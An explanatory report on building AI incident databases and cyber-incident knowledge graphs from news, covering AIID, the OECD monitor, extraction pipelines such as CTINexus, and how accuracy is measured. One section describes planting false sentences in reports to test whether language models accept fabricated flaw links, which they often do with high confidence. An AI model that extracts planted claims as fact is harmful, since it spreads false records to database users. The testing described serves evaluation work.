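# Automated Extraction of AI Incident Databases from News and Disclosures: Accuracy, Coverage, Trends and Risk Propagation

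## What are AI incident databases, and what would it take to fill one automatically?

An AI incident database is a public collection of records about events in which an AI system contributed to harm, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or a false face-recognition match leading police to arrest the wrong man. Each record contains a short summary, a date, the names of those involved and links to accounts of what happened. Aviation has had similar collections for decades, and software engineers have the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly disclosed security flaw its own number.

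AI incident databases are younger and depend mostly on journalists, because few laws require companies to report AI failures and fewer still make the reports public. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the existing reporting duties, chiefly those in the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI developers, and found that they are narrow and require no one to publish the reports.

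Reading the news and recording incidents by hand is slow. In cybersecurity, researchers have built software that extracts who did what to whom from free-text incident reports and stores it in a form that a computer can analyze. The same approach could in principle fill an AI incident database. How far people could rely on the output depends a good deal on what they want to use it for.

### Three existing databases

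The AI Incident Database (AIID) began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and is now a project of a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. According to the slides *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), its founders chose the word "incident" because "accident", "failure" and "malfunction" exclude intentional harm, and "vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" do not name events.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) currently defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system played a part. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true. To decide whether AI played enough of a part, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They classify potential harms that have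 yet to occur or come to light separately, as "issues".

The guide also distinguishes reports from incidents, a distinction on which all counting depends. A *report* is one text, such as a news article, a company disclosure or a court filing. An *incident* is one event, however many reports describe it. A second newspaper story or a later lawsuit about the same event adds a report but not an incident.

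People do this work by hand. Contributors send in texts, mostly news articles they happened to read, and editors decide which incident each one describes. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, which editors had sorted into 1,460 incidents, or about four texts for each. The work depends on very few people. The AI Incident Database's *About* page credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93. The database added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), and by late November the numbering had reached at least 1836. The highest number is only a rough guide to the database's size, because editors retire the numbers of duplicates.

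The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). AIM takes clusters of news articles from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, and uses language models to select which ones to include. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human, labour or intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm, or could still do so, but has not.

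Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM as of mid-2026. The combined total was about 18,935 on 12 November and 19,533 on 2 December, an increase of about 30 entries a day. AIID adds about 50 a month. This difference in speed makes automation appealing, but Mengesha and colleagues also found many more duplicates in AIM, along with general stories that describe no single event.

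The combined total of 19,533 includes many hazards that are news stories in which nothing has gone wrong, so it is not a count of AI harms. For example, entries for 1 December 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* include a warning from Denmark's central bank about cyber risk and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit.

The third collection is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, run by an independent public-interest project. It has the broadest scope of the three because it includes controversies as well as incidents, and covers algorithms and automated processes that are not considered AI.

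These differences in scope would change a count even if all three projects used the same news reports. Suppose a fraudster clones a relative's voice and almost persuades the victim to send money, but a bank employee steps in. AIID counts this as an incident because it is a near harm, while under the OECD's wording it looks like a hazard, at least if the victim suffered no other harm. A person has to choose which rule a program follows when it fills a database automatically.

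### One incident as data

On 5 December 2018 a can of bear repellent burst in an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, and the fumes made dozens of workers ill. This is Incident 2 in AIID. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, print extracts from two of its reports. One begins with a worker in critical condition and "another 54" who needed treatment after an automated machine punctured the can. In the other, a robot did the puncturing and 24 workers went to hospital. An editor who had read both, along with the rest of the coverage, might fill in a record like this:

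| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 5 December 2018 |
| Place | Amazon warehouse, Robbinsville, New Jersey |
| System | Warehouse robot |
| Developer | Amazon |
| Deployer | Amazon |
| Harmed party | Warehouse workers |
| Harm | Physical, from inhaling fumes; one worker in critical condition |
| People affected | 24 taken to hospital, 54 treated in all |

The record suits a human reader. For calculation it helps to break it into smaller pieces. An *entity* is a named thing in the text, such as a company, a product, a country or an AI model, and databases usually admit groups like "warehouse workers" as well. A *relation* is a stated link between two entities. Two entities and the relation between them make a *triple*, and the robbery-style question of who did what to whom becomes, for this incident:

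- warehouse robot, *developed by*, Amazon
- warehouse robot, *deployed by*, Amazon
- warehouse workers, *harmed by*, warehouse robot

Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) had already done most of the extraction. Their *Incident 2* page includes the line "Amazon developed and deployed an AI system, which harmed Warehouse Workers", labelled as an allegation, and the three triples follow directly from it. A program working only from the two news extracts would have no basis for the "developed by" triple, because the extracts do not name the machine's maker.

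Many triples stored together form a *knowledge graph*, a database in which entities are nodes and relations are the edges between them. If Amazon appears in a second incident, the new triples attach to its existing node. A user can then look up which systems, harms and other companies are one or two edges away.

Even a simple field such as the number of casualties can require judgement. The figures 24 and 54 are compatible because, according to the AI Incident Database's 17-report file on the case, 24 people went to hospital and emergency crews treated another 30 on the spot. Other reports are harder to reconcile. "Another 54" on top of the worker in critical condition would make 55, and an early count was "at least 17" sent to hospital. Two of the reports open with a caption saying that the can fell off a shelf. A program that relied on the caption would find no machine involved and could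 reasonably discard the report.

### From news story to graph

Doing the same thing by software takes six steps, and each works on whatever the step before has produced.

1. **Find relevant reports.** Out of the day's news, keep the articles that describe an AI system causing harm. The caption about the shelf is the sort of text that fails here.
2. **Extract entities and relations.** Pick out Amazon, the robot and the workers, and work out which of them did what.
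3. **Link names.** Decide that "Amazon", "Amazon.com" and "the retailer" are one company, and that the "automated machine" is the "robot". The usual term is *entity linking*.
4. **Match reports to incidents.** Recognise that 17 articles describe one burst can, so that it counts once.
5. **Label harm and cause.** Assign the event to categories, such as physical injury or malfunction, so that users can compare it with others.
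6. **Count or compute.** Add up incidents by year or sector, or run a calculation over the graph.

The order can vary. For instance, a program may match reports before extracting information. AIM already automates much of this list, though it stores each event as a summary with labels and does not build a graph of triples. At AIID, editors make the decisions.

### How to measure accuracy

Researchers test a program by comparing its output with a *reference set*, a batch of examples that people have labelled. Suppose people read 1,000 articles and judge that 50 describe an AI incident. The program flags 60 of the same 1,000 articles, including 40 of those 50.

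| Measure | What it gives | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of accepted articles that are correct | 40 / 60 | 67% |
| Recall | Share of the real ones that the program found | 40 / 50 | 80% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) | 0.73 |
| False-positive rate | Share of irrelevant articles wrongly accepted | 20 / 950 | 2.1% |

A third of what this program accepted is wrong, despite a false-positive rate of only 2.1%, because irrelevant articles vastly outnumber relevant ones. AIM has the same imbalance. The OECD estimates that AIM takes in about 1,000 AI-related events a day, nearly all of which it discards, so a filter that wrongly accepted just 1% of the irrelevant ones would let in about ten false entries daily.

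F1 is convenient for ranking programs but doesn't show which kind of mistake they make. If the precision and recall in the table were swapped, F1 would still be 0.73, but the program would miss a third of the incidents instead of a fifth.

The same measures work for triples. If a program extracts two of the three bear-repellent triples correctly and adds a false one, in which the robot harmed Amazon, its precision and recall are both two thirds.

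All of this assumes that the human labels are right, but people disagree about them. *Kappa* measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two people read the same 100 reports and mark whether the harm was physical. Both answer yes for 20 and no for 60, and they disagree on the other 20, with each person answering yes for ten of them. Raw agreement is 80%. Each person answers yes 30% of the time, so if they marked reports at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of them. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would give. When two people reach a kappa of only 0.52, a program's score against either person's labels is hard to interpret.

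These figures exclude events that no journalist wrote about. Recall is the share of incidents in the supplied texts that a program finds, so a program can score 100% even if most real incidents never reach the database.

### Reliable enough for what?

Finding cases is the use that requires the least accuracy. A safety engineer looking for earlier accidents with warehouse robots can discard a wrong result in a minute, and whether the database lists 24 or 54 casualties matters little as long as the link to the source works. Repeated coverage also makes incidents easier to find. If a program recognises each relevant report half the time and its misses are independent, it will find an incident with one report 50% of the time, one with four reports 94% of the time, and one with 17 reports almost always. Real misses are not independent, because newspapers copy each other's wording, so the true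 figures for incidents with several reports would be lower. The program is most likely to miss incidents with little coverage, which may be the ones the engineer wants.

Measuring a trend is more demanding, because errors that a reader could overlook still affect the total. It matters most that the errors stay consistent over time. A program that finds 60% of reported incidents every year gives totals that are too low but a correct rate of change. If an upgrade raises its recall from 60% to 75% while the true number stays at 100 a year, the recorded count rises from 60 to 75, a 25% increase caused entirely by the upgrade. The OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling its earlier entries for consistency.

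Human editors can produce the same effect. Atherton says a cluster of incidents from Kosovo in mid-2026 arose partly because he chose to search that country's press, and he warns against treating the cluster as a measure of how often harm occurred there.

The third use is estimating *risk propagation*: whether, and by how much, an incident at one node of the graph raises the risk at the nodes connected to it. An insurer might want to know whether a failure at one AI supplier makes trouble more likely at the firms that buy from it. This calculation follows the edges, so it can be wrong even when the incident counts are right. If a program files "Amazon" and "Amazon.com" as two companies, the total number of incidents does not change, but Amazon's history is split between two nodes, and each looks safer than the real company. If the program swaps "deployed by" and "harmed by", the total is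 again unchanged, but the risk is passed in the wrong direction. Errors also accumulate as chains get longer. If each edge has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of three edges is entirely right only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

AIID's page for each organisation or group lists "related entities", which would be easy to load into a graph as edges. Atherton and McGregor caution that such a listing means only that two names occur in the same incident, and they warn against inferring ownership, partnership or control from it. For example, the page for *Large language model developers* lists the Government of Australia, partly because of an incident in which grant reviewers reportedly fed applications into a generative AI tool. An edge showing a supplier relationship through which risk could travel needs a source that states that relationship.

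## How do cyber incident reports become a knowledge graph?

Most knowledge graphs in cybersecurity store technical details such as malware names, software flaws and suspicious internet addresses. Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023) built one closer to what an AI incident database would need. In *Knowledge mining of unstructured information*, they extracted who attacked whom from news stories about cyberattacks and added each victim's country, industry, products and parent company. They wanted to give managers and policymakers a readable overview and to use the graph to calculate a risk score for each organisation.

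The pipeline uses grammar rules and small trained models instead of a large language model, which makes it dated but lets a reader follow its decisions by hand.

### From article to victim

An analyst supplies a list of links to news reports. The program downloads each page, if the site allows it, and strips out code, links and embedded content. Most of the remaining work relies on spaCy, a free software library for analysing text.

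1. The program parses the grammar. It marks noun phrases and verb phrases, treating expressions such as "gained access to" as single verbs, and turns each sentence into triples of subject, verb and object.
2. It resolves co-references, which means grouping phrases that refer to the same thing, such as "Larkfield Hospital" and "the hospital". A separate library, NeuralCoref, does this.
3. It tags named entities and puts them into the triples in place of vaguer phrases, so that "the hospital" becomes "Larkfield Hospital".
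4. It scores each entity as a possible victim. The program has a list of attack verbs, such as "hacked" and "breached", in all their forms. When a triple contains one of them in the active voice, the object gains a point. In the passive voice the subject gains it.
5. It counts how often each entity appears and notes the order in which they appear, because journalists tend to name the victim early and often.
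6. It rescales all three measures to run from 0 to 1 within the article, adds them up and ranks the entities. The one with the highest total goes into the graph as the victim.

Take an invented sentence: "Microsoft said that Larkfield Hospital was breached by Red Lynx and that the gang had hacked the hospital before." The verb "was breached" is passive, so its subject, the hospital, gains a point. "Had hacked" is active, so its object gains a point, and that is the hospital again. If "the gang" and "the hospital" count as mentions of the entities they refer to, the scores are:

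| Entity | Attack verbs | Frequency | Order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0 (no points) | 0 (1 mention) | 1 (named first) | 1.0 |
| Larkfield Hospital | 1 (2 points) | 1 (2 mentions) | 0.5 (named second) | 2.5 |
| Red Lynx | 0 (no points) | 1 (2 mentions) | 0 (named third) | 1.0 |

The program correctly picks the hospital as the victim. To find the attacker, it reverses the rule about voice, which gives both points to Red Lynx. It then adds the triple (Larkfield Hospital, *attackedBy*, Red Lynx) to the graph.

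Suppose the article mentions Microsoft three more times, perhaps because a company spokesperson explains the attack. Microsoft then has four mentions and the other two entities have two each, so its frequency score rises to 1 and theirs fall to 0. Microsoft's total becomes 2.0 and the hospital's 1.5. The program labels Microsoft as the victim, although both attack verbs point to the hospital. The three measures carry equal weight, so any entity that comes first and appears most often scores at least 2, regardless of the verbs.

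Mistakes in early stages also carry over into later ones. If the co-reference library wrongly ties "the gang" to Microsoft, the second triple becomes "Microsoft hacked Larkfield Hospital", and the scoring rule will treat Microsoft as a possible attacker. *Context-aware Entity-Relation Extraction for Threat Intelligence Knowledge Graphs* (Mouiche and Saad, 2026) describes such error propagation as a common weakness of pipelines that extract information in stages.

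Once the program has identified a victim, it looks up the name in DBpedia, a public database of facts taken largely from Wikipedia. A tool called DBpedia Spotlight uses the surrounding words to choose between possible meanings of the name. If the program finds a record, it copies the organisation's country, industry, products and parent company into the graph. If it finds none, as is likely for a small hospital, it keeps the name as it appeared in the article and adds only the attack.

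Finally, the program compares the names in the graph and joins those with sufficiently similar spelling. This would probably join "Cl0p" and "Clop", two spellings of one ransomware gang's name. It can't join aliases that look nothing alike, such as APT35, Charming Kitten and Phosphorus, which are all names for the same Iranian hacking group. It could also wrongly join two different organisations with nearly the same name.

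### What the graph contains

The graph has five types of node: entity, country, industry, product and attacker. "Entity" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this field, because it covers only organisations that someone attacked and their parent or child companies. Five relations connect the nodes:

| Relation | What it connects | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| *attackedBy* | Entity to attacker | News text, with gaps filled by hand-made records |
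| *hasCountry* | Entity to country | DBpedia and hand-made records |
| *hasIndustry* | Entity to industry | DBpedia and hand-made records |
| *hasProduct* | Entity to product | DBpedia |
| *hasParent* | Entity to parent company | DBpedia |

Takko and colleagues kept the list short so that people could read the graph. By comparison, *TRACE* (2026), a newer cybersecurity graph that uses language models, has 56 node types and 112 edge types.

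The hand-made records came from Hackmageddon, a website on which Paolo Passeri has listed significant cyberattacks since 2011. Each entry gives the date, target, country, industry, type of attack and, where known, the attacker, and links to the original report. Passeri still maintains the site, and its *Information Security Timelines & Statistics* page counts 438 incidents for October 2026 and now links to a separate timeline of rogue AI agents.

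Takko and colleagues used the entries for January 2017 to April 2021, which cover more than 7,000 attacks. After filtering, their graph had 12,966 nodes and 18,476 edges, with 6,825 attack triples. The industries with the most connections were the public sector and healthcare, and the countries with the most were the US and the UK. Among companies, technology giants such as Google and Amazon had the most.

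None of these totals is a count of incidents. An attack that lasts several days produces one triple for each day. Some nodes are placeholders. The part of the graph around Microsoft includes attackers labeled "unknown_607" and "unknown_3963", which suggests that each unidentified attacker received its own node. If so, a single gang behind twenty unattributed attacks would appear as twenty attackers.

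Most of the graph's edges describe organisations rather than attacks. Even if every attack triple has its own edge, the remaining 11,651 edges, or 63%, record where organisations are based, what they do and who owns them. That information came from DBpedia and Passeri's entries, so its correctness depends little on the accuracy of the text extraction.

### How often the program found the right victim

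Passeri's entries name the target of each attack, so the researchers used them as a reference set. The program ranked the true victim first in 60% of cases, in its top two in 75%, and in its top three in 83%. The 2021 preprint and the published paper report the same figures, but neither gives the number of articles used to calculate them.

A typical article contained 10 to 20 entities, so picking one at random would identify the victim 5–10% of the time. Simple rules are a fairer baseline. Choosing the entity that appears most often, or the one that appears first, identified the victim about 50% of the time and placed it in the top three about 70% of the time. Parsing, co-reference and verb scoring together added about 10 percentage points to first-choice accuracy and 13 to top-three accuracy.

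The program makes one first choice per article. If each article has one true victim, every wrong choice is both a false entry and a missed victim, so precision and recall are also 60%.

The paper's abstract calls this "sufficiently accurate". It may well be for an analyst who sees a shortlist of three names beside the article, because the shortlist includes the right name five times out of six. But a graph needs one name for each victim. If the program had chosen the victim for all 6,825 attack triples at 60% accuracy, about 2,730 would point to the wrong organisation. The errors would probably be unevenly spread, because the scoring favours names that are prominent in an article, as the Microsoft example shows. The graph could therefore list well-known companies as victims of attacks they had only commented on.

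No comparable figure exists for the attackers in the "who attacked whom" triples. The attacker was unknown in most entries, so the researchers had nothing to check the program's answers against.

### How much of the work people did

The finished graph doesn't test what would happen if software did everything. Of the six steps from news story to graph that the previous section set out, Passeri had already done three:

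| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Find relevant reports | Passeri |
| Extract entities and relations | Software, with gaps filled from Passeri's entries |
| Link names | Software |
| Match reports to incidents | Passeri |
| Label the event | Passeri, with some details from DBpedia |
| Count or compute | Software |

Every link came from a list of cyberattacks in which each entry was a single event, so the program never had to decide whether an article described a cyberattack or whether two articles described the same one. In a real deployment, the researchers expected analysts to supply their own news sources, which would leave both decisions to someone else.

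Passeri's entries also supplied parts of the graph. Some websites blocked the program and some links had stopped working. When an article or an entity was missing, Takko and colleagues filled the gap from his entries. They also added his country and industry labels throughout, because DBpedia lacks many smaller organisations and classifies industries inconsistently. They acknowledge that without his entries the graph would have had fewer entities and a different structure. His industry labels also connect the whole graph into a single network.

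The setup section of Takko and colleagues' 2021 preprint mentions the added country and industry labels but not the substituted articles and entities, so anyone who read only that version could easily overestimate how much of the graph came from automated reading. Even the published version doesn't report how many victims came from Passeri's entries. It describes filling in missing entities but not what happened to wrong ones, so the share of incorrect victims in the final graph is unknown.

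The researchers also dropped entries with no specific victim, such as "various victims in multiple countries", entries with an inexact country or industry, and any record that did not yield a single coherent attack triple. These choices are reasonable for building a clean graph, but they could exclude many attacks. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023), which analyses the same website's data, found that 27.7% of attacks had "Multiple" as their country and 19.9% had it as their industry. The filter tends to remove attacks that hit many organisations at once, which are some of the most informative for studying how risk spreads.

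The filter also missed some, such as "Multiple Industries", which the finished graph lists as one of Microsoft's industries. Any other company with that label would appear to share an industry with Microsoft, even if the two had nothing in common.

Other projects that turn news into cyber data also rely on people. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, uses automated techniques to collect material for its Cyber Events Database, but researchers review and classify the events by hand.

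### How language models changed the design

After hand-written rules and before today's language models, several groups trained neural networks to extract knowledge graphs from reports. *Research information systems and knowledge graphs*, a review article, describes a system that processes after-action reports on malware. One model identifies the entities, another predicts the relations between them, and the system then merges comparable entities from different sources. Such models can learn patterns that no one wrote as rules, but they need large amounts of labelled text. To add a new type of entity, researchers have to label more text and train the models again.

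CTINexus, a system from Virginia Tech and UC Berkeley, avoids most of that by giving a general-purpose language model instructions and a few examples. In *CTINEXUS*, Cheng, Bajaber and colleagues tested the system mainly with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. CTINexus works in three phases.

The first phase extracts triples. The prompt assigns the model the role of a security analyst, lists the relevant entity types, and specifies a fixed format for the triples. It also includes two example reports that people have already turned into triples. The program picks these from a labelled collection by converting every report into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finding the two whose embeddings are closest to the new report's. It puts the closest example last, because language models tend to give more weight to text near the end of a prompt. The model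 then returns all the triples in a single answer. An alternative design queries the model about every pair of entities separately, which would take 190 queries for 20 entities.

The model processes the whole report as language, so it needs no list of attack verbs or rules for active and passive voice. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a report on the Akira ransomware gang, in which "a ransom note is left" after infection. An older system, EXTRACTOR, recorded the note as the subject, whereas CTINexus recorded that the malware leaves the note. Language models can still make this kind of mistake. When the researchers used the weaker GPT-3.5, it swapped the subject and object in a triple about hijacked servers.

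CTINexus restricts entity types but lets the model describe relations in free text. This captures more of each report but makes the graph harder to use in calculations. A program can easily count edges labelled *attackedBy*, but it needs another step to recognise that "hijacked", "claimed responsibility for attacks on" and "infected" may all mean the same thing.

The second phase merges different names for the same entity. The language model first assigns each entity a type, such as malware or threat actor. Within each type, the program compares embeddings and merges any entities whose similarity exceeds 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical. In the Akira report, this joins "the Trojan", "the ransomware Trojan" and "the ransomware". Sorting by type first keeps "Akira", the gang, separate from ".akira files", which its malware leaves behind. A separate rule keeps technical identifiers from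 being merged by mistake, because CVE-2023-23397 and CVE-2023-23392 look almost the same but refer to different security flaws.

This is a clear improvement on comparing spelling, but CTINexus does it only within one report at a time, and a database has to merge names across thousands of reports. According to *BEACON* (2026), no earlier method did this reliably for reports from different sources. In its example, some reports on the Cl0p gang's campaign against users of Oracle software mention the gang's earlier MOVEit campaign as background, and a language model comparing the reports can wrongly treat the two campaigns as one.

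The third phase predicts missing links. After merging, the triples from a report often form several separate clusters. The program finds the entity with the most edges in each cluster, called here the central entity, and treats the best-connected central entity as the topic of the report. It then prompts the language model to predict how each of the other central entities relates to the topic. The Akira report produced five clusters, with "Akira" as the topic, so the model had to predict four links to join them.

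These links need more caution than the rest, because they may not be explicit in the report. The prompt's wording, "What do you think is the relationship" between two entities, implies that there is one. This assumption is fairly safe when both entities come from a short report about a single gang. It would be riskier for a news story about an AI failure that mentions a competitor's product for comparison, since the model might generate a false connection between the two companies.

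This design still requires human work, though less of it. Cheng and colleagues recommend giving the program at least 100 labelled samples to choose examples from, and warn that incorrect or badly formatted ones degrade the results. Processing a report with GPT-4 took about 67 seconds and cost 15 cents on average, so 7,000 reports would have cost roughly $1,000.

For AI incidents, the most attractive feature of CTINexus is that its categories are easy to change. The researchers switched it to a different security vocabulary by rewriting the list of types in the prompt and supplying matching examples, without retraining the model. Someone building an AI incident graph could do the same with types such as "AI system", "developer", "deployer" and "harmed party". They could also leave out the predicted links, because CTINexus returns these in a separate list from the triples it extracted, according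 to its page on PyPI, a public index of Python packages.

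## How accurate is extraction from cyber and cloud incident reports?

Takko and colleagues' program picked the right victim 60% of the time. Papers on newer systems often report scores well above 80%, but many of the highest scores come from tests on single sentences or short paragraphs, while an incident database has to be filled from whole documents.

### Short passages and full reports

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, compared the lengths of the texts used in earlier studies. In three tests, the inputs averaged 18, 20 and 106 words, and the reported precision was 0.83, 0.89 and 0.88, respectively. Real reports are much longer. For example, the US government's emergency directive on the SolarWinds hack has 1,764 words.

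Mezzi and colleagues tested language models on 350 full reports, which averaged 3,009 words; the longest had 21,569. The reports, written by security companies and bloggers, covered attacks by 86 hacking groups between 2008 and 2020. The researchers compared the models' answers with a hand-checked dataset. The models had to extract four things: the group responsible, the campaign (the group plus the date the attack began), the CVE numbers of the software flaws it exploited, and the attack vector (how the attackers got in, such as through a malicious email attachment).

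The three models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, all from 2024. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among them when the prompt contained instructions but no examples.

| Field | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Campaign | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
| CVE numbers | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.76–0.80 |
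| Attack vector | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.62–0.74 |

The paper's headline precision of 0.76 matches the average of Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores on the four fields, but those scores vary widely. The models named the right group about as often as the short-text systems found their entities, but about three in ten of the CVE numbers they returned were wrong.

Length alone therefore can't explain the lower average. The tasks also differ. Labelling a single sentence only requires recognising that "APT37" is the name of a hacking group, while working on a full report requires determining whether APT37 carried out the reported attack.

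Adding examples to the prompt raised F1 on CVE numbers for all three models, by 0.03 to 0.06, but lowered it on hacking groups by 0.03 to 0.07. Further training on labelled reports cut every model's campaign score to around 0.6, though it raised Gemini's F1 on attack vectors from 0.71 to 0.87.

Studies still report high scores on short texts. Mouiche and Saad tested their system on individual sentences and reported an F1 of 0.93 for entities and 0.98 for relations. The relation score is less impressive than it looks because they generated the relation labels automatically from a table of permitted pairs. For example, if a sentence mentions a hacking group and a place, the label is "has attack location". A model can score highly by learning the table, without working out whether the group attacked that place.

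### Why long reports cause errors

A report about one attack usually mentions others, and may list earlier victims of the same group or other groups that used the same technique. Mezzi and colleagues suggest that models confuse this background with the main event. In their example, a model extracted everything correctly from one paragraph of a report, but returned extra groups and start dates when given the whole report.

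Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, tested this explanation on the same collection, using 315 distinct reports. The main subjects were two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, with the more expensive GPT-6.1-Sol as a check on whether a stronger model would do better. All three date from 2026. Qian fixed the prompts, the scoring and the pass marks before running the tests. On the 93 reports in the test set, the two cheaper models scored as follows:

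| Field | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking group | 0.28–0.34 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Attack technique | 0.17–0.30 | 0.81 |
| CVE numbers | 0.06–0.07 | 0.86–0.88 |

GPT-6.1-Sol did no better on CVE numbers, with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.90.

These precision figures are far lower than those of Mezzi and colleagues, but the two sets are not comparable, so the gap doesn't show that models got worse. Qian counted everything a model extracted, while the reference answers list only the main entities in each attack. GLM-5.3-Flash returned an average of 15 CVE numbers per report, and the reference answers never contain more than two. Mezzi and colleagues used a scoring method that concentrated on the main entities.

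The more useful part of the study is its breakdown of what the models extracted. Qian took a sample of 360 items and had two other language models judge whether each one appeared in the report and whether it belonged to the attack. Weighted to represent the full output, the results were:

| Type of item | Share |
|---|---|
| In the report, but only as background | 66% |
| Part of the attack, but missing from the reference answers | 20% |
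| In the reference answers | 13% |
| No support in the report | 1% |

Qian describes these as shares of the models' errors, but they add up to 100% only if the correct answers are included. Among the errors alone, background accounts for about three quarters.

No person checked these judgements, and the two judging models agreed with a kappa of 0.68, or 0.79 without the borderline cases, so the percentages are approximate. The finding that invention is rare has firmer support, because a separate text search found at least 99.7% of the wrong CVE numbers somewhere in the report. A safeguard that only checks whether a name appears in the source would therefore catch almost none of these errors.

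A fifth of the items, shown in the second row of the table, were arguably correct. They counted as errors only because the people who built the reference set had chosen to record less. The same output would have higher precision for someone who wanted every flaw involved in an attack.

Clearer instructions solved part of the problem. When Qian told the models to return only the main entities, the average F1 per report for hacking groups rose from 0.68 to 0.79 with DeepSeek and from 0.64 to 0.80 with GLM, but the score for CVE numbers barely changed. Limiting DeepSeek to three answers removed many wrong CVE numbers, which raised precision from 0.06 to 0.38. It didn't make the model much better at identifying the right ones, and the average F1 per report stayed flat.

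### Can confidence scores identify the errors?

If wrong answers came with low confidence, editors could check only the low-confidence answers and accept the rest. Mezzi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, the only model they used whose answer probabilities were available. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For example, if a model is 90% confident in a set of answers and 65% of them are right, the gap is 0.25. GPT-4o's gap was 0.13 for attack vectors, 0.16 for hacking groups, 0.25 for campaigns and 0.28 for CVE numbers. If an editor accepted every answer above 90% confidence, many more than 10% of them could be wrong.

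They also called the models inconsistent, but the evidence for that is weaker for extraction. They ran each prompt ten times, and the resulting interval for any extraction score was at most 0.02 wide. The models could still make different mistakes in each run and get similar scores, so a database might not come out the same twice. Scores varied more, by up to 0.06, on another task in which the models answered questions about hacking groups from memory.

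Qian compared several ways of measuring confidence. Asking the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 was nearly useless in most cases. They typically gave 80 or more, although only 5–32% of their answers matched the reference set.

A better method was to run the extraction five times and count how often each answer came back. Among the hacking groups DeepSeek returned, the 30% that recurred most often had a precision of 0.50, compared with 0.32 for the full list. The same method roughly tripled precision for CVE numbers, but only to 0.17–0.19, so more than four in five of the top-ranked answers were still wrong.

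For hacking groups, the number of times a name appeared in the report was an even better guide. Takko and colleagues' program also used name counts to find victims. Counting names didn't work for attack techniques, because writers often describe a technique without using its standard name.

Qian then inserted one false sentence into each of 45 test cases. When the sentence linked a made-up flaw to the attack, DeepSeek accepted the link in 96% of cases and GLM in all of them, usually with high confidence. A model asked what a report contains should include the claims the report makes, so this is not exactly a reading error, but it does mean that a model's high confidence doesn't show that the source is right.

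Another version of the test did expose a reading error. The inserted sentence mentioned a made-up flaw and marked it as unrelated to the case. DeepSeek still linked the flaw to the attack 27% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 98 out of 100. GLM did so 4.5% of the time. Qian concludes that people can use confidence scores to choose which entries to check first, but not to establish whether an entry is true.

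### How the matching rule changes the score

Scoring an extracted triple requires a rule for when it matches one in the reference set. Hakim and Song (2026), in *Ranked by the Matcher*, looked for this rule in the papers behind 12 systems and benchmarks for security reports. They could reproduce it for only five. They found no rule in four others, and the remaining three named a general method but left out details such as the similarity threshold. CTINexus is one of these three, because its paper accepts triples that "semantically match" without defining the term.

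In their example, a program extracts the triple (APT29, *uses*, Cobalt Strike), where APT29 is a hacking group and Cobalt Strike is a tool. The human label is (APT29, *deployed*, Cobalt Strike Beacon). A strict rule might require all three parts to be identical, while a lenient one might ignore the relation and accept a name that contains the other:

| Part | Program | Reference set | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
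|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | APT29 | APT29 | Match | Match |
| Relation | uses | deployed | No match | Ignored |
| Object | Cobalt Strike | Cobalt Strike Beacon | No match | Match |
| Verdict | | | Wrong | Right |

If this were the only triple in the report, the program's F1 would be 0 under the strict rule and 1 under the lenient one.

The lenient rule can count errors as correct, although most readers would probably prefer it in this case. The same rule would treat "Amazon" and "Amazon Web Services" as one company, and ignoring the relation would make "sued" equivalent to "supplied". Some rules even accept a triple with its subject and object reversed, so a program could get a perfect score while confusing the attacker with the victim.

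Hakim and Song measured the scoring rule's effect on real output. They scored one set of triples, which GPT-4o had extracted from 149 reports, under seven rules, and F1 ranged from 0.16 to 0.70. They also scored the output of ten systems on 50 shared reports under eight rules, and 11 of the 45 pairs of systems changed order depending on the rule. One system, GraphRAG, scored 0 when everything had to match exactly and 0.41 when the relation didn't count.

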